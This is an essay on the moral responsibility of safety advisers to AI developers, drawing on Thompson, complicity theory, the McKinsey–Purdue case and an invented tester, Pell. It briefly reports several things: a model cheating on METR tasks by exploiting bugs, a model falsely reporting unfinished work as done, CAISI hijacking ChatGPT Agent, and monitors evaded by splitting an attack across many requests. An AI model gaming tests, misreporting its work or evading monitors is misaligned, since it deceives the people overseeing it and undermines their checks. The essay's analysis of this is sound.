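# Advising AI developers on safety: responsibility for the ends the advice serves

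## What safety advisers do for AI developers

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems and release them to customers. Technical experts advise these developers on safety. They test new systems for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, work out what causes the faults they find, propose repairs, and say whether the result is fit to release. Some work for the developer, and others work for nonprofit research groups, consultancies or governments. In this report, an adviser is any person or organisation that gives a developer expert advice on safety without making the final decision.

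The work is ethically difficult because the same advice can produce both a result the adviser wants and one the adviser may not want. Fixing a flaw that lets criminals misuse a system also removes a reason to withhold it. A test used to warn the public how capable a system has become also gives the developer's engineers a score to improve on.

### Who advises, and who decides

Employees work most closely with the systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles their advice when a system's abilities could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends the safeguards that a system needs before release. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees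 the decision. OpenAI was rewriting these April 2025 rules by August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In November the company published a newer account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), in which a model must pass a safety review before it moves to each new stage. The advisory group and the board committee remain, though OpenAI now writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The position of the staff below that level is less clear. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

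Outside evaluators work with AI developers under different arrangements. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do with little human help, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it access to their models and some free use of them. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it offers to pay every outside assessor, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the result. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly and has discussed trials with nonprofits that would bring their own funding. The same evaluator can also have different access at different companies. Six METR researchers now work at Anthropic with access close to an employee's,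 according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

The remaining advisers are government institutes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute test models and report flaws to developers under voluntary agreements, which OpenAI described in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

All of them leave the final decision to the developer. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described the usual cycle for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) as testing, fixes and more testing, after which the developer decides whether to release the model. Anthropic wrote that it had deployed its model Claude Opus 4.5 "informed by" its tests, a phrase that fairly describes the adviser's role. Developers can also decide to hold a model back, as OpenAI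 did with GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026 because it wanted more time to meet its own safety standards.

Law has begun to require outside advice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, and an Illinois statute that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. As the paper describes them, both provisions cover testing and auditing, not the decision to release a model. Advisers also get most of their evidence through developers, because developers choose who may examine a model and in what form. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) takes this point from earlier research on access.

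### Four kinds of advice

Advice to developers comes in four kinds: measurement, diagnosis, remedy and verdict.

Safety advisers measure what a system can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to find the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The model often cheated, by which METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task had ruled out. Counting those attempts as failures gave about 11.3 hours, counting them as successes gave over 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

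Safety advisers diagnose why a system fails. In 2025 a CAISI team attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. The team found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. On further analysis, the team found that the flaws became dangerous when combined with a technique for hijacking the agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could have let an attacker take over the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

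Safety advisers recommend remedies for faults. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, it deliberately retrained the model to be harmful to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with it. OpenAI then asked outside assessors, including METR, to criticise the method. They recommended changes, and OpenAI adopted some, recorded which ones, and explained why it declined the others. These recommendations were for fixing a test, but advisers recommend fixes to models and safeguards in the same way.

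A verdict is a judgement on whether to release a model. The Safety Advisory Group gives one when it recommends that a model's safeguards are, or are not, enough for deployment. Outsiders' published judgements can influence the decision without going that far. In its account of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also gave its view that the model did not reach the "Critical" level of self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's rule for a model at that level is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, so METR had in effect found that one reason for stopping did not apply. A month earlier, in a review of the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR was assessing the developer's argument and left open whether the conclusion was true.

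### An invented case

Real engagements mix these kinds of advice, and outsiders seldom see the whole exchange. An invented one is easier to examine.

Dunmore, a developer, has trained a model that can write and run software for hours without supervision. It plans to release the model in six weeks, ahead of a rival's. It hires Pell, who runs a small independent testing group, and asks her for four things.

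1. Pell is to measure the model's hacking ability. She runs it, with its refusals switched off, against a set of practice networks and counts how many it breaks into.

2. She is to explain why Dunmore's monitor misses misuse. The monitor is a second AI model that reads users' requests and flags attacks, and in Dunmore's own trials it missed three attempts in ten. Pell finds that it judges each message separately, so an attack spread over twenty innocent-looking requests gets through.

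3. She is to say what Dunmore must fix before release. This is a request for a remedy, but half a verdict comes with it: whoever lists what must be fixed before release implies that release is acceptable once the list is done.

4. She is to help the model finish long tasks more reliably. After several hours it loses track, repeats steps, and sometimes reports work as complete that it has not done. Dunmore's manager files this request under safety, because an agent that forgets its instructions can do damage. Customers will also pay more for an agent that remembers them.

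The second request closely resembles work that safety advisers have done. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses.

Pell has no vote on the release. In her fourth task, as in her work on the monitor, she diagnoses and fixes a fault, but this one limits what the model can do.

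### What a developer's goals are

Dunmore's managers would tell Pell that all four tasks serve the company's goals. They could mean any of three things by that.

One end that safety advice can serve is the developer's stated mission. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and Dunmore's would be much the same. Almost anyone could endorse a mission this broad, so it is a poor guide to what a particular piece of advice will be used for.

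Working aims are more specific than mission statements, such as releasing a model in six weeks, keeping a lead over a rival or meeting a revenue target. They guide most day-to-day decisions, and outsiders often have to infer them. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Because this allegation is about working aims, a mission statement could neither prove nor refute it, and it has not yet been tested in court.

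A developer also foresees effects that it does not seek. Dunmore knows that some customers will try to use its model for theft. One way to tell such an effect from an aim is to ask whether Dunmore would consider its plan a failure if the effect never happened. Dunmore would be delighted if no thief ever used the model, but not if the release slipped by three months. A developer's ends are what it is trying to bring about, so they include its working aims and, to the extent that it guides what the company does, its mission. They do not include effects that the company only foresees, however confidently it predicts them. Whether an adviser may disregard those effects is a separate question.

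### Four senses of "responsible"

Suppose Dunmore only partly repairs the monitor and releases the model on time. A year later, thieves use the model to copy patient records from a hospital, splitting the attack into small requests of the kind Pell described. Somebody says Pell is responsible. This could mean four things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

Calling her responsible could mean that she helped to cause the theft. Perhaps Dunmore would have delayed the release without her list of repairs, or the thieves learned the trick from her published findings. Whether she helped to cause it is a question of fact, and saying that she did does not by itself criticize her, since even a storm can be responsible for a flood in this sense.

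It could mean that Pell is answerable, meaning that she owes people an explanation and the hospital may properly ask her to justify her part. Her justification may be good enough to clear her. For example, she may have warned Dunmore in writing that the repair was incomplete.

Pell would be to blame only if she had acted wrongly and had no adequate excuse, for instance if she had reported the repair as complete when she knew it was partial.

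It could also mean that Pell now has a duty to act. She understands the weakness better than almost anyone, and other developers may use monitors built the same way, so perhaps she ought to warn them. Because this duty concerns what to do now, it could fall on a colleague who joined her group last week and had no part in the original advice. Pell could have it too, even if her work made no difference to the theft.

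### Dual use and capability uplift

People usually apply the term "dual use" to technologies. OpenAI's framework treats all three of the abilities it tracks as dual use. Biological and chemical knowledge can yield cures or weapons, cybersecurity skills can protect systems or break into them, and AI that speeds up AI research can bring useful abilities sooner or make AI systems harder for people to control. Advice is also dual use when it can serve both protection and the building or release of more dangerous systems. Pell's explanation of the monitor's blind spot is an example, because Dunmore can use it to catch more attacks and also to defend its release date.

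OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is a likely example. According to the announcement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training for monitoring, debugging and alignment (making a system behave as its developers intend), and their findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI expects those researchers to use the findings to improve safety, but debugging a training run can also simply produce a better model.

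Capability uplift is the increase in what a system or its developer can do that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without the advice. OpenAI uses a similar comparison to judge how much a model helps a would-be weapon-maker. Its "High" threshold for biology is meaningful "counterfactual assistance" to a novice, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For Pell, the comparison is with Dunmore working alone. If its engineers would have fixed the model's forgetfulness in five months and they do it in two with her help, her uplift is that the model gains the capability three months earlier. The developer can also gain capability, as when Dunmore's engineers keep her practice networks and train the next model on them.

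Defensive analysis is work whose main effect is to reveal, limit or repair a danger. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities that more than 100 participants from 11 countries helped to prepare, sets a similar limit by covering only work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". The word "merely" allows for work that does both.

Pell's position raises three questions. When does she share responsibility, in any of the four senses, for what Dunmore does with her advice? Can her technical findings be free of moral and political values, and if so, should they be? How can she, or anyone checking her work, separate defensive analysis from help that makes Dunmore's models more capable?

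## Whether the adviser answers for the client's decision: cause, intention and role

When thieves use Dunmore's model to rob the hospital, Pell's simplest defence is that Dunmore decided to release it. Many people would accept this. Thompson (2004), in *The Responsibility of Advisers*, recalls stories of Chinese emperors who pickled their ministers when a decision went wrong, and notes that opinion has since reversed. People now commonly assume that an adviser to government is not responsible for what an official does with the advice, unless the adviser deceived the official or did some other wrong the official could not have expected.

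Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, rejects three arguments for that assumption: that the adviser did not cause the outcome, did not intend it, or was only filling a role. He objects that each argument makes one feature of the adviser's relationship with the client the only test of responsibility, though he thinks each could contribute to a full account if heavily modified. His essay, first published in 1983, deals with one kind of adviser, and he suspected that anyone who wanted a general theory would have to build it from studies of particular kinds. His conclusions therefore apply to Pell only where his reasons for them also apply. Much of his reasoning that bears on her case is in his later work on large organisations.

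### The client's free choice

The causal excuse has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she caused it.
2. If someone else makes a free and informed choice between her act and the outcome, that choice is the cause and her act is not.
3. The client made such a choice.
4. So the adviser is not responsible for the outcome.

The second premise is a legal doctrine, *novus actus interveniens*, Latin for "a new act intervening". Its best-known modern defenders are H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Suppose a homeowner leaves a ladder against his fence. If the wind blows it onto a neighbour's car, the homeowner caused the damage. If a burglar uses it to climb into the neighbour's bedroom, most people would say that the burglar caused the theft because, unlike the wind, he chose to act, even though the theft could not have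 happened without the ladder.

Without a rule of this kind, responsibility would extend very far. *Finis for Novus Actus?* (Williams 1989) describes an extreme view on which everyone has a duty to act so that others are not led to cause harm, even others they never helped or encouraged. On this view, a chemistry teacher would have to answer for a bomb that a former pupil made.

Bertram (2005), in *Jimmy Doyle on human agency*, summarises an argument by the philosopher Jimmy Doyle that takes the doctrine further. Doyle holds that one human action can never be among the causes of another, because actions are caused by people, not by earlier events. This would clear every adviser, but it would also mean that a man who hires a killer does not cause the killing. Anyone who agrees with Doyle therefore needs some other ground for holding the man responsible, and that ground may cover some advisers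 too. Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another’s free intentional action*, offers one possibility, arguing that someone can be fully to blame, though perhaps not solely, for another person's free act if she intentionally created the conditions for it in a way that caused it. An adviser who steers a client towards a crime she wants to happen would meet that condition, but Pell would not, since she wants no theft.

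Advice also fits the doctrine badly because an adviser gives the client a reason to act, whereas the homeowner's ladder gave the burglar only an opportunity. Suppose Dunmore's chief executive releases the model because Pell reported that the monitor was sound. Anyone explaining his decision would have to mention her report. Under the doctrine, his choice breaks the causal chain because it was free and informed, but her report affected the outcome by informing him. The more carefully he weighed her findings, the more his decision depended on them. Hart and Honoré themselves treated giving someone a reason to act as a separate kind of connection between people.

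Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, uses a less demanding test of causation. A person is a cause of an outcome if it would not have happened without what she did or failed to do. Thompson adjusts the test for cases in which someone else would have brought the outcome about anyway. A person who passes the test need not be the most important cause or responsible for the whole outcome. When people single out a main cause, they also consider what they expected each person to do. An oil company executive may have contributed less to a disaster than the workers on the rig, but if he neglected his duty, people may fairly name him as one of its most important causes.

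The causal excuse rests on confusing these two judgements. Dunmore made the decision, which is a good reason to call it the main cause of the release, but this does not show that Pell was not a cause at all. The excuse is right that there is a minimum condition for being a cause. If Dunmore's managers never opened Pell's report and would have acted the same way without it, she did not contribute to what they did.

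### Intended and foreseen harm

An adviser who admits that she contributed can still say that she never meant any harm. On this argument, people are responsible only for what they intend, and an adviser intends to give good advice. She may have foreseen that the client would use it badly, but she did not intend it.

The same distinction separates Dunmore's aims from the effects it only foresees. Pell would not consider her work on the monitor a failure if nobody ever robbed a hospital, so she does not intend the robbery. Criminal lawyers call a result "directly intended" if someone aims at it, and "obliquely intended" if he foresees it as certain without aiming at it. Duff discusses both in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*.

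Most people give the distinction some weight. A dentist who hurts a patient while filling a tooth is not doing what a torturer does, even if the pain is as bad. An engineer who tells a haulage company that a bridge can carry forty tonnes knows that the company will send heavier lorries across it than before. If she had to answer for every such effect as though she had intended it, she could hardly give an honest figure.

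But the excuse works only if intention determines whether someone is responsible at all, and it does not. A driver who races through a village to get home early doesn't intend to hit anyone, but if he does, the villagers will still blame him. On Thompson's criteria, people are responsible for the outcomes they cause, intended or not, unless they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Foresight counts against them, because they cannot plead ignorance of a result they foresaw.

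Real ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Thompson's executive is still responsible if he did not foresee which precaution a drilling crew would skip, because he should have known that such mistakes were probable when everyone had strong incentives to finish quickly. Pell knows that Dunmore is racing a rival and wants to release its model in six weeks, so she can foresee that Dunmore may cut a repair short, even if she does not foresee the hospital theft.

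Almost anyone can also avoid responsibility by describing their intention narrowly enough. A getaway driver can say that he meant only to earn his fee. We can prevent this by asking what would make the advice fail. If a client asks how to sell more of a drug, the advice fails unless people buy more of it, so the adviser intends the extra sales however she feels about them. She may still not intend the addictions that follow. Intending a harm is worse than accepting it, so intention helps to show how bad her conduct was. But deciding how much to blame someone who only accepts a harm requires a theory of complicity.

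### What a role can excuse

The third excuse relies on a division of labour in which advisers give advice, managers make the decisions, and someone who does her own job properly is not responsible for how others do theirs. On this view, if Pell did her job, Dunmore alone is responsible for the release.

Institutions have sound reasons to divide the work this way. If Pell shaded her figures to get the outcome she preferred, she would be making a decision that nobody had assigned to her, and Dunmore could no longer trust her measurements. Some professions make neutrality a duty partly for this reason. Punishing advisers for bad outcomes would also distort their advice, by leading them to hedge.

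How much a role excuses the person in it depends on the checks around that role. A defence lawyer may try to free a client she believes guilty because a prosecutor argues the other side and a court decides. Pell works with fewer such checks. Nobody at Dunmore's release meeting speaks for hospitals, and the company that makes the decision also profits from it. An adviser to an elected government at least serves people whom voters can remove.

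Pell's role can excuse her for not stopping the release, since she had no vote, and for not checking matters that Dunmore assigned to others. It cannot excuse careless testing or silence about a fault that Dunmore hired her to find. Nor can it excuse her choice to take or keep the job, because she makes that choice for herself rather than as part of the job.

Thompson argues that officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they did not choose their options, and that judging them fairly requires specifying which alternatives were realistically available. Pell could have refused the fourth request, put a warning in writing or resigned. A person's role can also add to their responsibility. Dunmore hired Pell because she understands hacking tests, so she cannot claim the ignorance that might excuse a junior manager.

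### The problem of many hands

All three excuses are more tempting when many people are involved. In *The Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) and *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), Thompson discusses how hard it is to say who is morally responsible for a political outcome when many officials contributed to it in many ways. Companies have the same problem. At Dunmore, Pell finds the fault, an engineer designs the repair, a manager shortens it to save a fortnight, a committee reads a summary, and the chief executive approves the release, so each of them can blame the others.

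Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, finds it inadequate to blame either whoever is in charge or the group, though both answers are common. He observes that a leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers little for it, and that people often then stop looking for anyone else responsible. If only the organisation is to blame, either all its members are equally guilty or all are excused, whatever each one did.

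He would trace responsibility to individuals further than people usually do, by describing outcomes more exactly. Perhaps no one person counts as the cause of all the environmental harm from an oil spill, but investigators may well find who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, no one at Dunmore caused the whole hospital theft, but one manager caused the monitor to go out half repaired.

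Thompson accepts that even after this method has given each person a fair share of the blame, the harm can be greater than all those shares together. He therefore proposes looking ahead as well as back. An organisation should appoint named overseers to monitor how it divides up work and decisions, and to change that structure or recommend changes to it. If the overseers fail, everyone will know whom to blame. They must be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because people often learn how an organisation really works by getting close to it.

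The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 illustrates what Thompson wants to avoid. Its members deliberately declined to judge individuals and wrote instead of a "failure of imagination", which implied only that everyone should be more imaginative. Thompson argues that this left reformers unable to tell from the report which jobs to redesign.

Dunmore could apply his remedy by making one person responsible for getting each of Pell's findings to the people who decide and ensuring that they record a reply. But an overseer who can only recommend changes is another adviser, and she can offer the same three excuses as Pell if the managers ignore her.

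### McKinsey's advice to Purdue Pharma

Between 2004 and 2019, the consulting firm McKinsey worked on 75 projects in the United States for Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Purdue paid McKinsey about $93.5 million. In December 2024 McKinsey settled criminal and civil investigations into this work and agreed that the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Statement of Facts* was true. The document quotes internal emails and presentations at length, so it shows in unusual detail what advisers told a client and what the client did next.

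Some of McKinsey's work for Purdue was safety advice. Purdue wanted to replace OxyContin with a pill that was harder to crush or dissolve, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, did not approve it in 2008. McKinsey then proposed tougher tests, such as trying to break the pill with hammers, graters and spice grinders and soaking it in orange juice and cooking oil. The FDA approved the new pill in 2010 as an improvement but warned that people intent on abusing it would probably find a way. The new pill also extended Purdue's protection from generic competitors.

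McKinsey next analysed where people were abusing OxyContin, so that Purdue could predict and prevent further abuse. In December 2010 the consultant leading this study told Purdue that relatively few doctors accounted for a high proportion of prescriptions, some of them "for unclear reasons". Purdue shelved the study around March 2012.

Sales had fallen after the new pill appeared, and Purdue attributed much of the fall to a drop in prescriptions for people abusing the drug. In 2013 it hired McKinsey to find ways to increase revenue. Under McKinsey's plan to "turbocharge" sales, Purdue sent its representatives to the doctors most likely to write more prescriptions, some of whom were already writing 25 times as many as comparable doctors. The consultants helped identify these doctors using the same commercial data source they had used to study abuse. Purdue paid $7.45 million for the project.

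McKinsey could argue that Purdue made the decisions. Purdue "chose to move forward" with several elements of the plan, its representatives visited the doctors, and the doctors wrote the prescriptions, some of them illegally. If each free choice breaks the causal chain, the chain from McKinsey to any patient is broken several times. Yet McKinsey agreed that focusing on these doctors "resulted in" prescriptions that were unsafe and medically unnecessary. The director of Purdue's sales force also credited the project when explaining his staff's unusually high bonuses.

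Prosecutors avoided the problem of the broken causal chain by charging McKinsey with helping. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Attachment 4 to Deferred Prosecution Agreement* charges that McKinsey conspired with Purdue to aid and abet the misbranding of drugs, in this case drugs supplied without valid prescriptions. The acts cited, which are not a complete list, come from the part of the agreed facts that begins after Purdue had dropped the abuse study. The charge was therefore mainly about McKinsey's sales advice, although the firm had also advised Purdue earlier on the abuse study and the tests of the new pill.

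It is clearer what McKinsey intended than what it caused. The sales plan could succeed only if doctors prescribed more OxyContin, so McKinsey intended the additional prescriptions. The plan did not require anyone to become addicted or overdose. But the firm knew how dangerous the drug was and that a Purdue affiliate had pleaded guilty in 2007 to marketing it as less addictive than other painkillers. Its consultants also knew that some prescribers ran "pill mills", practices that supplied opioids in bulk under the guise of medical treatment. After visiting a pharmacist, one consultant noted that the man had a gun and was shaking, and that abuse was "definitely a huge issue".

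McKinsey's knowledge of individual doctors is harder to establish. Purdue kept a list of prescribers whom it suspected of abuse and had told its representatives not to visit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's statement, Purdue's sales targets included some of these doctors without McKinsey's knowledge. But the statement also records that in January 2014 a McKinsey consultant passed on to Purdue a complaint that the targets still included them. McKinsey deserves some credit for this, though afterwards it could hardly claim that such mistakes were unforeseeable.

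The excuse that McKinsey was only an adviser fails more plainly. McKinsey understood that part of its job was to strengthen the managers inside Purdue who favoured more aggressive selling. It then took the lead in presenting the plan to the sales force, and wrote workshop documents and a script for a taped interview. An adviser who takes sides inside the client and helps to carry out the decision can't claim to have only advised. Several people within McKinsey were also involved. The head of the abuse study sent the email about the few heavy prescribers, while other consultants sent the emails about raising sales.

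Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2024), McKinsey must pay $650 million. Of this, about $323 million settles civil claims, $231 million is a criminal penalty, $93.5 million is a forfeiture equal to everything Purdue had paid the firm, and $2 million goes to a fraud unit in Virginia. McKinsey had previously reached settlements worth $989.9 million over its sales and marketing work for Purdue.

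In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations into McKinsey*, officials said the case was the first in which a management consulting firm had faced criminal responsibility for advice that led to a client's crime. McKinsey has not been convicted. Prosecutors agreed to defer the charges for five years and then ask the court to dismiss them if the firm keeps to the terms. No judge or jury has decided whether the facts that McKinsey admitted amount to a crime. The announcement ends with a standard notice that its details are "merely allegations", but this understates what the firm conceded, because it agreed that the facts and the criminal allegations were true and accepted responsibility for its conduct. On the civil side, McKinsey admits the underlying facts, while the department "contends" that the firm knowingly caused false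 claims on public health programmes.

The settlement also establishes little about individual responsibility. One prosecutor said the department was holding a senior executive responsible for the advice, but the only charge announced against the executive, former partner Martin Elling, was for destroying records. The payments do not measure McKinsey's share of the harm either, because the agreement treats calculating restitution as impracticable.

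In its apology, quoted in Claims Journal (2024), McKinsey concedes that it "should have appreciated the harm opioids were causing" and should not have taken on the sales and marketing work. According to the agreed facts, the firm knew the dangers and chose to continue, which is worse than the ignorance its apology suggests. These facts support holding McKinsey causally responsible for at least some of the additional prescriptions, and they make it answerable for the plan. They also support blaming the firm, because it knew the dangers and intended the sales, however a court might have ruled on the criminal charge.

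### Pell's four requests

Dunmore's requests to Pell differ from what Purdue asked of McKinsey in 2013. Three of the four are for information about a danger or ways to reduce it. Even so, the excuses do not protect Pell equally well on all of them.

The arguments from cause, intention and role best defend the adviser's measurement of the model's hacking ability. If Dunmore's managers would have released the model whatever she found, her measurement did not contribute to the release. She is causally responsible if a low count persuaded them. But she aimed only at an accurate figure, and her role most clearly protects reporting one. She is still answerable for how she got it. The hospital could ask whether her practice networks were harder to break into than a real hospital's, which would have made the model look safer than it was, and whether she told Dunmore so. She would be to blame only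 if she had been careless or had hidden the difference.

The thieves used the weakness that Pell found in the monitor, but it was there before she arrived. She helped to cause the theft only if they learned of the weakness from her published findings, or if her explanation led Dunmore to think that a partial repair would be enough. The theft is the opposite of what she intended. As an adviser, she is not to blame for leaving the repair to others, but she would be to blame if she learned that it was incomplete and said nothing. She is therefore answerable for what she told Dunmore, and a clear written warning would clear her of most of the blame.

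Even if all three excuses succeed, she might still have a duty to warn other developers whose monitors share the weakness, because the excuses are about a decision that Dunmore has already made.

Whether the list of repairs makes her responsible for the release depends on what she wrote in it. If she asked for a full repair and Dunmore stopped halfway, Dunmore acted against her advice. The causal excuse is most convincing in this case, because she had given Dunmore a reason to wait. If she listed the partial repair as sufficient, Dunmore did as she advised, and she cannot treat the release as a side effect, because the list was meant to make release acceptable. She would be causally responsible if the list persuaded Dunmore to go ahead, and answerable for her judgement that a partial repair was enough. She would be to blame if she had lowered her standard to meet the six-week deadline, but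 not if the evidence at the time reasonably supported her judgement.

Helping the model to finish long tasks is the closest of the four to McKinsey's sales work. Her advice succeeds only if the model becomes more reliable, so she intends the new capability. A safety adviser's role does not cover the work just because a manager labelled it as safety. She does not intend any theft, but a model that can keep track of a task for hours is also more useful to thieves, and she should foresee that because her job is to measure hacking ability.

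Whether she helped to cause the theft depends on the dates. Her help brought the fix forward by three months, but the thieves struck a year after the release, when the model would have been just as reliable without her. On the simple test, she did not cause the theft, though she did cause the capability to arrive early. If the thieves had struck during those three months, she could also have been a cause of the theft.

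She is answerable for the early arrival. Whether she is also to blame depends on whether it was wrong to give that help, knowing what she knew. Cause, intention and role together do not settle that question. In the meantime, she has a duty to tell Dunmore that the gap in its monitor is more dangerous now, because the model has become better at the long attacks the monitor misses.

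## Complicity without shared aims

Suppose Pell thinks Dunmore is wrong to race its rival, and would be glad if the release were delayed by a year. She took the job to make hospitals safer, and told the managers so. It seems odd to call her complicit in a plan she hopes will fail.

Complicity means knowingly and voluntarily contributing to a wrong committed mainly by someone else. Philosophers disagree about whether an accomplice must also join in the wrongdoer's project, and lawyers disagree about whether she must want the crime to happen.

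### Taking part and contributing

In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that complicity depends on taking part. He thinks people act as a group when each has a participatory intention, which is an intention to do a part in bringing about a collective end. Anyone who acts on such an intention is accountable for the wrong the group does, however little difference her own part made.

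According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a report of one of his talks, Kutz was challenging two common assumptions: that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and that they are accountable only if they could have controlled whether it happened. Members of a large group often meet neither condition. Hundreds of planes firebombed Dresden in 1945, and the city might have burned just the same if any one pilot had been ill that day. On Kutz's view, each pilot is accountable anyway because he flew as part of the raid.

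A participant does not have to like the collective end. A pilot who hates the raid still keeps formation so that it will succeed, and an engineer at Dunmore who resents the deadline still prepares the model for release. Pell's case is harder because it depends on how we describe the project. She can say that she never joined a project to get the model out in six weeks, but she plainly joined one to make it fit for release. People can easily find a convenient description of a project, as they can of their intentions, so participation is a hard test for outsiders to apply.

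*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018) proposes, as an alternative to Kutz's account, that a person can be complicit because her professional role depends on the principles that make up the organisation. This would implicate a Dunmore release manager more easily than Pell, because the manager's job would not exist without the company's release rules, while Pell would still be a tester if Dunmore closed.

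Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin do not require the accomplice to join anything. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), they distinguish participating in a project from contributing to it. A householder who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door has contributed to the troop's project without joining the troop. Lepora and Goodin count someone as complicit if she meets three conditions:

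1. Her contribution was neither involuntary nor accidental.
2. She knew that she was contributing, or her ignorance of it was culpable.
3. She knew that what the other person was doing was wrong, or her ignorance of that was culpable.

None of these conditions depends on what she wanted. Some philosophers reply that nobody can be responsible for a wrong without intending something. Lepora and Goodin agree, but think intending the contribution is enough. A donor who knows that a cheque will buy weapons for a massacre intends to sign the cheque, whether or not he wants the massacre.

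A more practical worry is that the conditions make too many people complicit. If Dunmore's release is wrong, the electricity company that knowingly powers its computers is complicit too. Lepora and Goodin can accept this because, in their sense, a complicit person only has "a case to answer", and she may have a good answer. In the terms already applied to Pell, she is answerable, but whether she is to blame depends on further facts.

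This seems the better test for outside advisers, because they often influence a decision without belonging to the group that makes it. Kutz's account is more useful for large staffs in which no single person makes much difference, though Lepora and Goodin have a reply for such cases too. When four marksmen hit a prisoner's heart at the same moment, none of them makes a difference, but Lepora and Goodin point out that any one of them would have if the other guns had jammed. They count this as a potential contribution, which they consider enough for complicity. Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, instead starts from Kutz's principle when addressing wrongs such as genocide, which seem to be more than the sum of the individual murders.

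### What determines how much blame

Lepora and Goodin argue that an accomplice's blame depends on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible she is for contributing to it, how much she contributed, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

The badness factor measures how bad the wrong is, not how wicked the person who commits it is. In one example, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots another woman. Jim does something worse than Sam, because he kills the woman. But Sam is more to blame, because he acts freely while Jim acts under duress. An accomplice can therefore deserve more blame than the person she helps.

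Pell is responsible only if she acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing, and knew the main act was wrong. Ignorance does not excuse her, however, if she could and should have found out. She could not have known the thieves' names, but she could have asked Dunmore how long the full repair would take.

The size of the contribution has the most parts. Each of them can apply to an adviser.

| Part | The contribution is greater when | Example |
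|---|---|---|
| Centrality | the wrong depends on it in more of the likely ways the wrong could happen, and it supplies more of what the wrong needs | Dunmore's board will probably not approve a release without Pell's list |
| Proximity | fewer chances and choices remain before the wrong | She approves the final version on the morning of the release |
| Irreversibility | nobody can undo its effects | Dunmore relies on her report to publish the model for anyone to download |
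| Temporality | it comes in time to affect the wrong, which a later act can do only if the wrongdoing continues | She defends a reckless release, which encourages Dunmore to repeat it |
| Planning role | she helps to make the plan and does not merely follow it | She suggests releasing the model after a partial repair |
| Responsiveness | she adapts her work to help the plan succeed | She drops slow tests to protect the deadline |

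Lepora and Goodin define centrality partly as a ratio. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that Dunmore will release the model recklessly relying on its own tests, a 20 percent chance relying on Pell's list, and a 10 percent chance relying on another consultant. The total chance of a reckless release is 80 percent. Pell's list is necessary only in the cases where Dunmore relies on it, so the ratio is 20 to 80, or one quarter.

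They calculate this from what people could expect beforehand, which changes the judgement on Pell's help with long tasks. That help turned out not to cause the theft, but when she gave it, nobody knew when a theft would happen. If there was a real chance of a theft during the three months her help saved Dunmore, she made a potential contribution to it.

Shared purpose also comes in degrees. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, which applies the framework to fertility medicine, lists three ways it can vary: how much the purposes overlap, how strong the shared purpose is, and how far it guides what the accomplice does. For example, a tester who owns shares in Dunmore may hope for an early release but still do exactly what she would have done without the shares.

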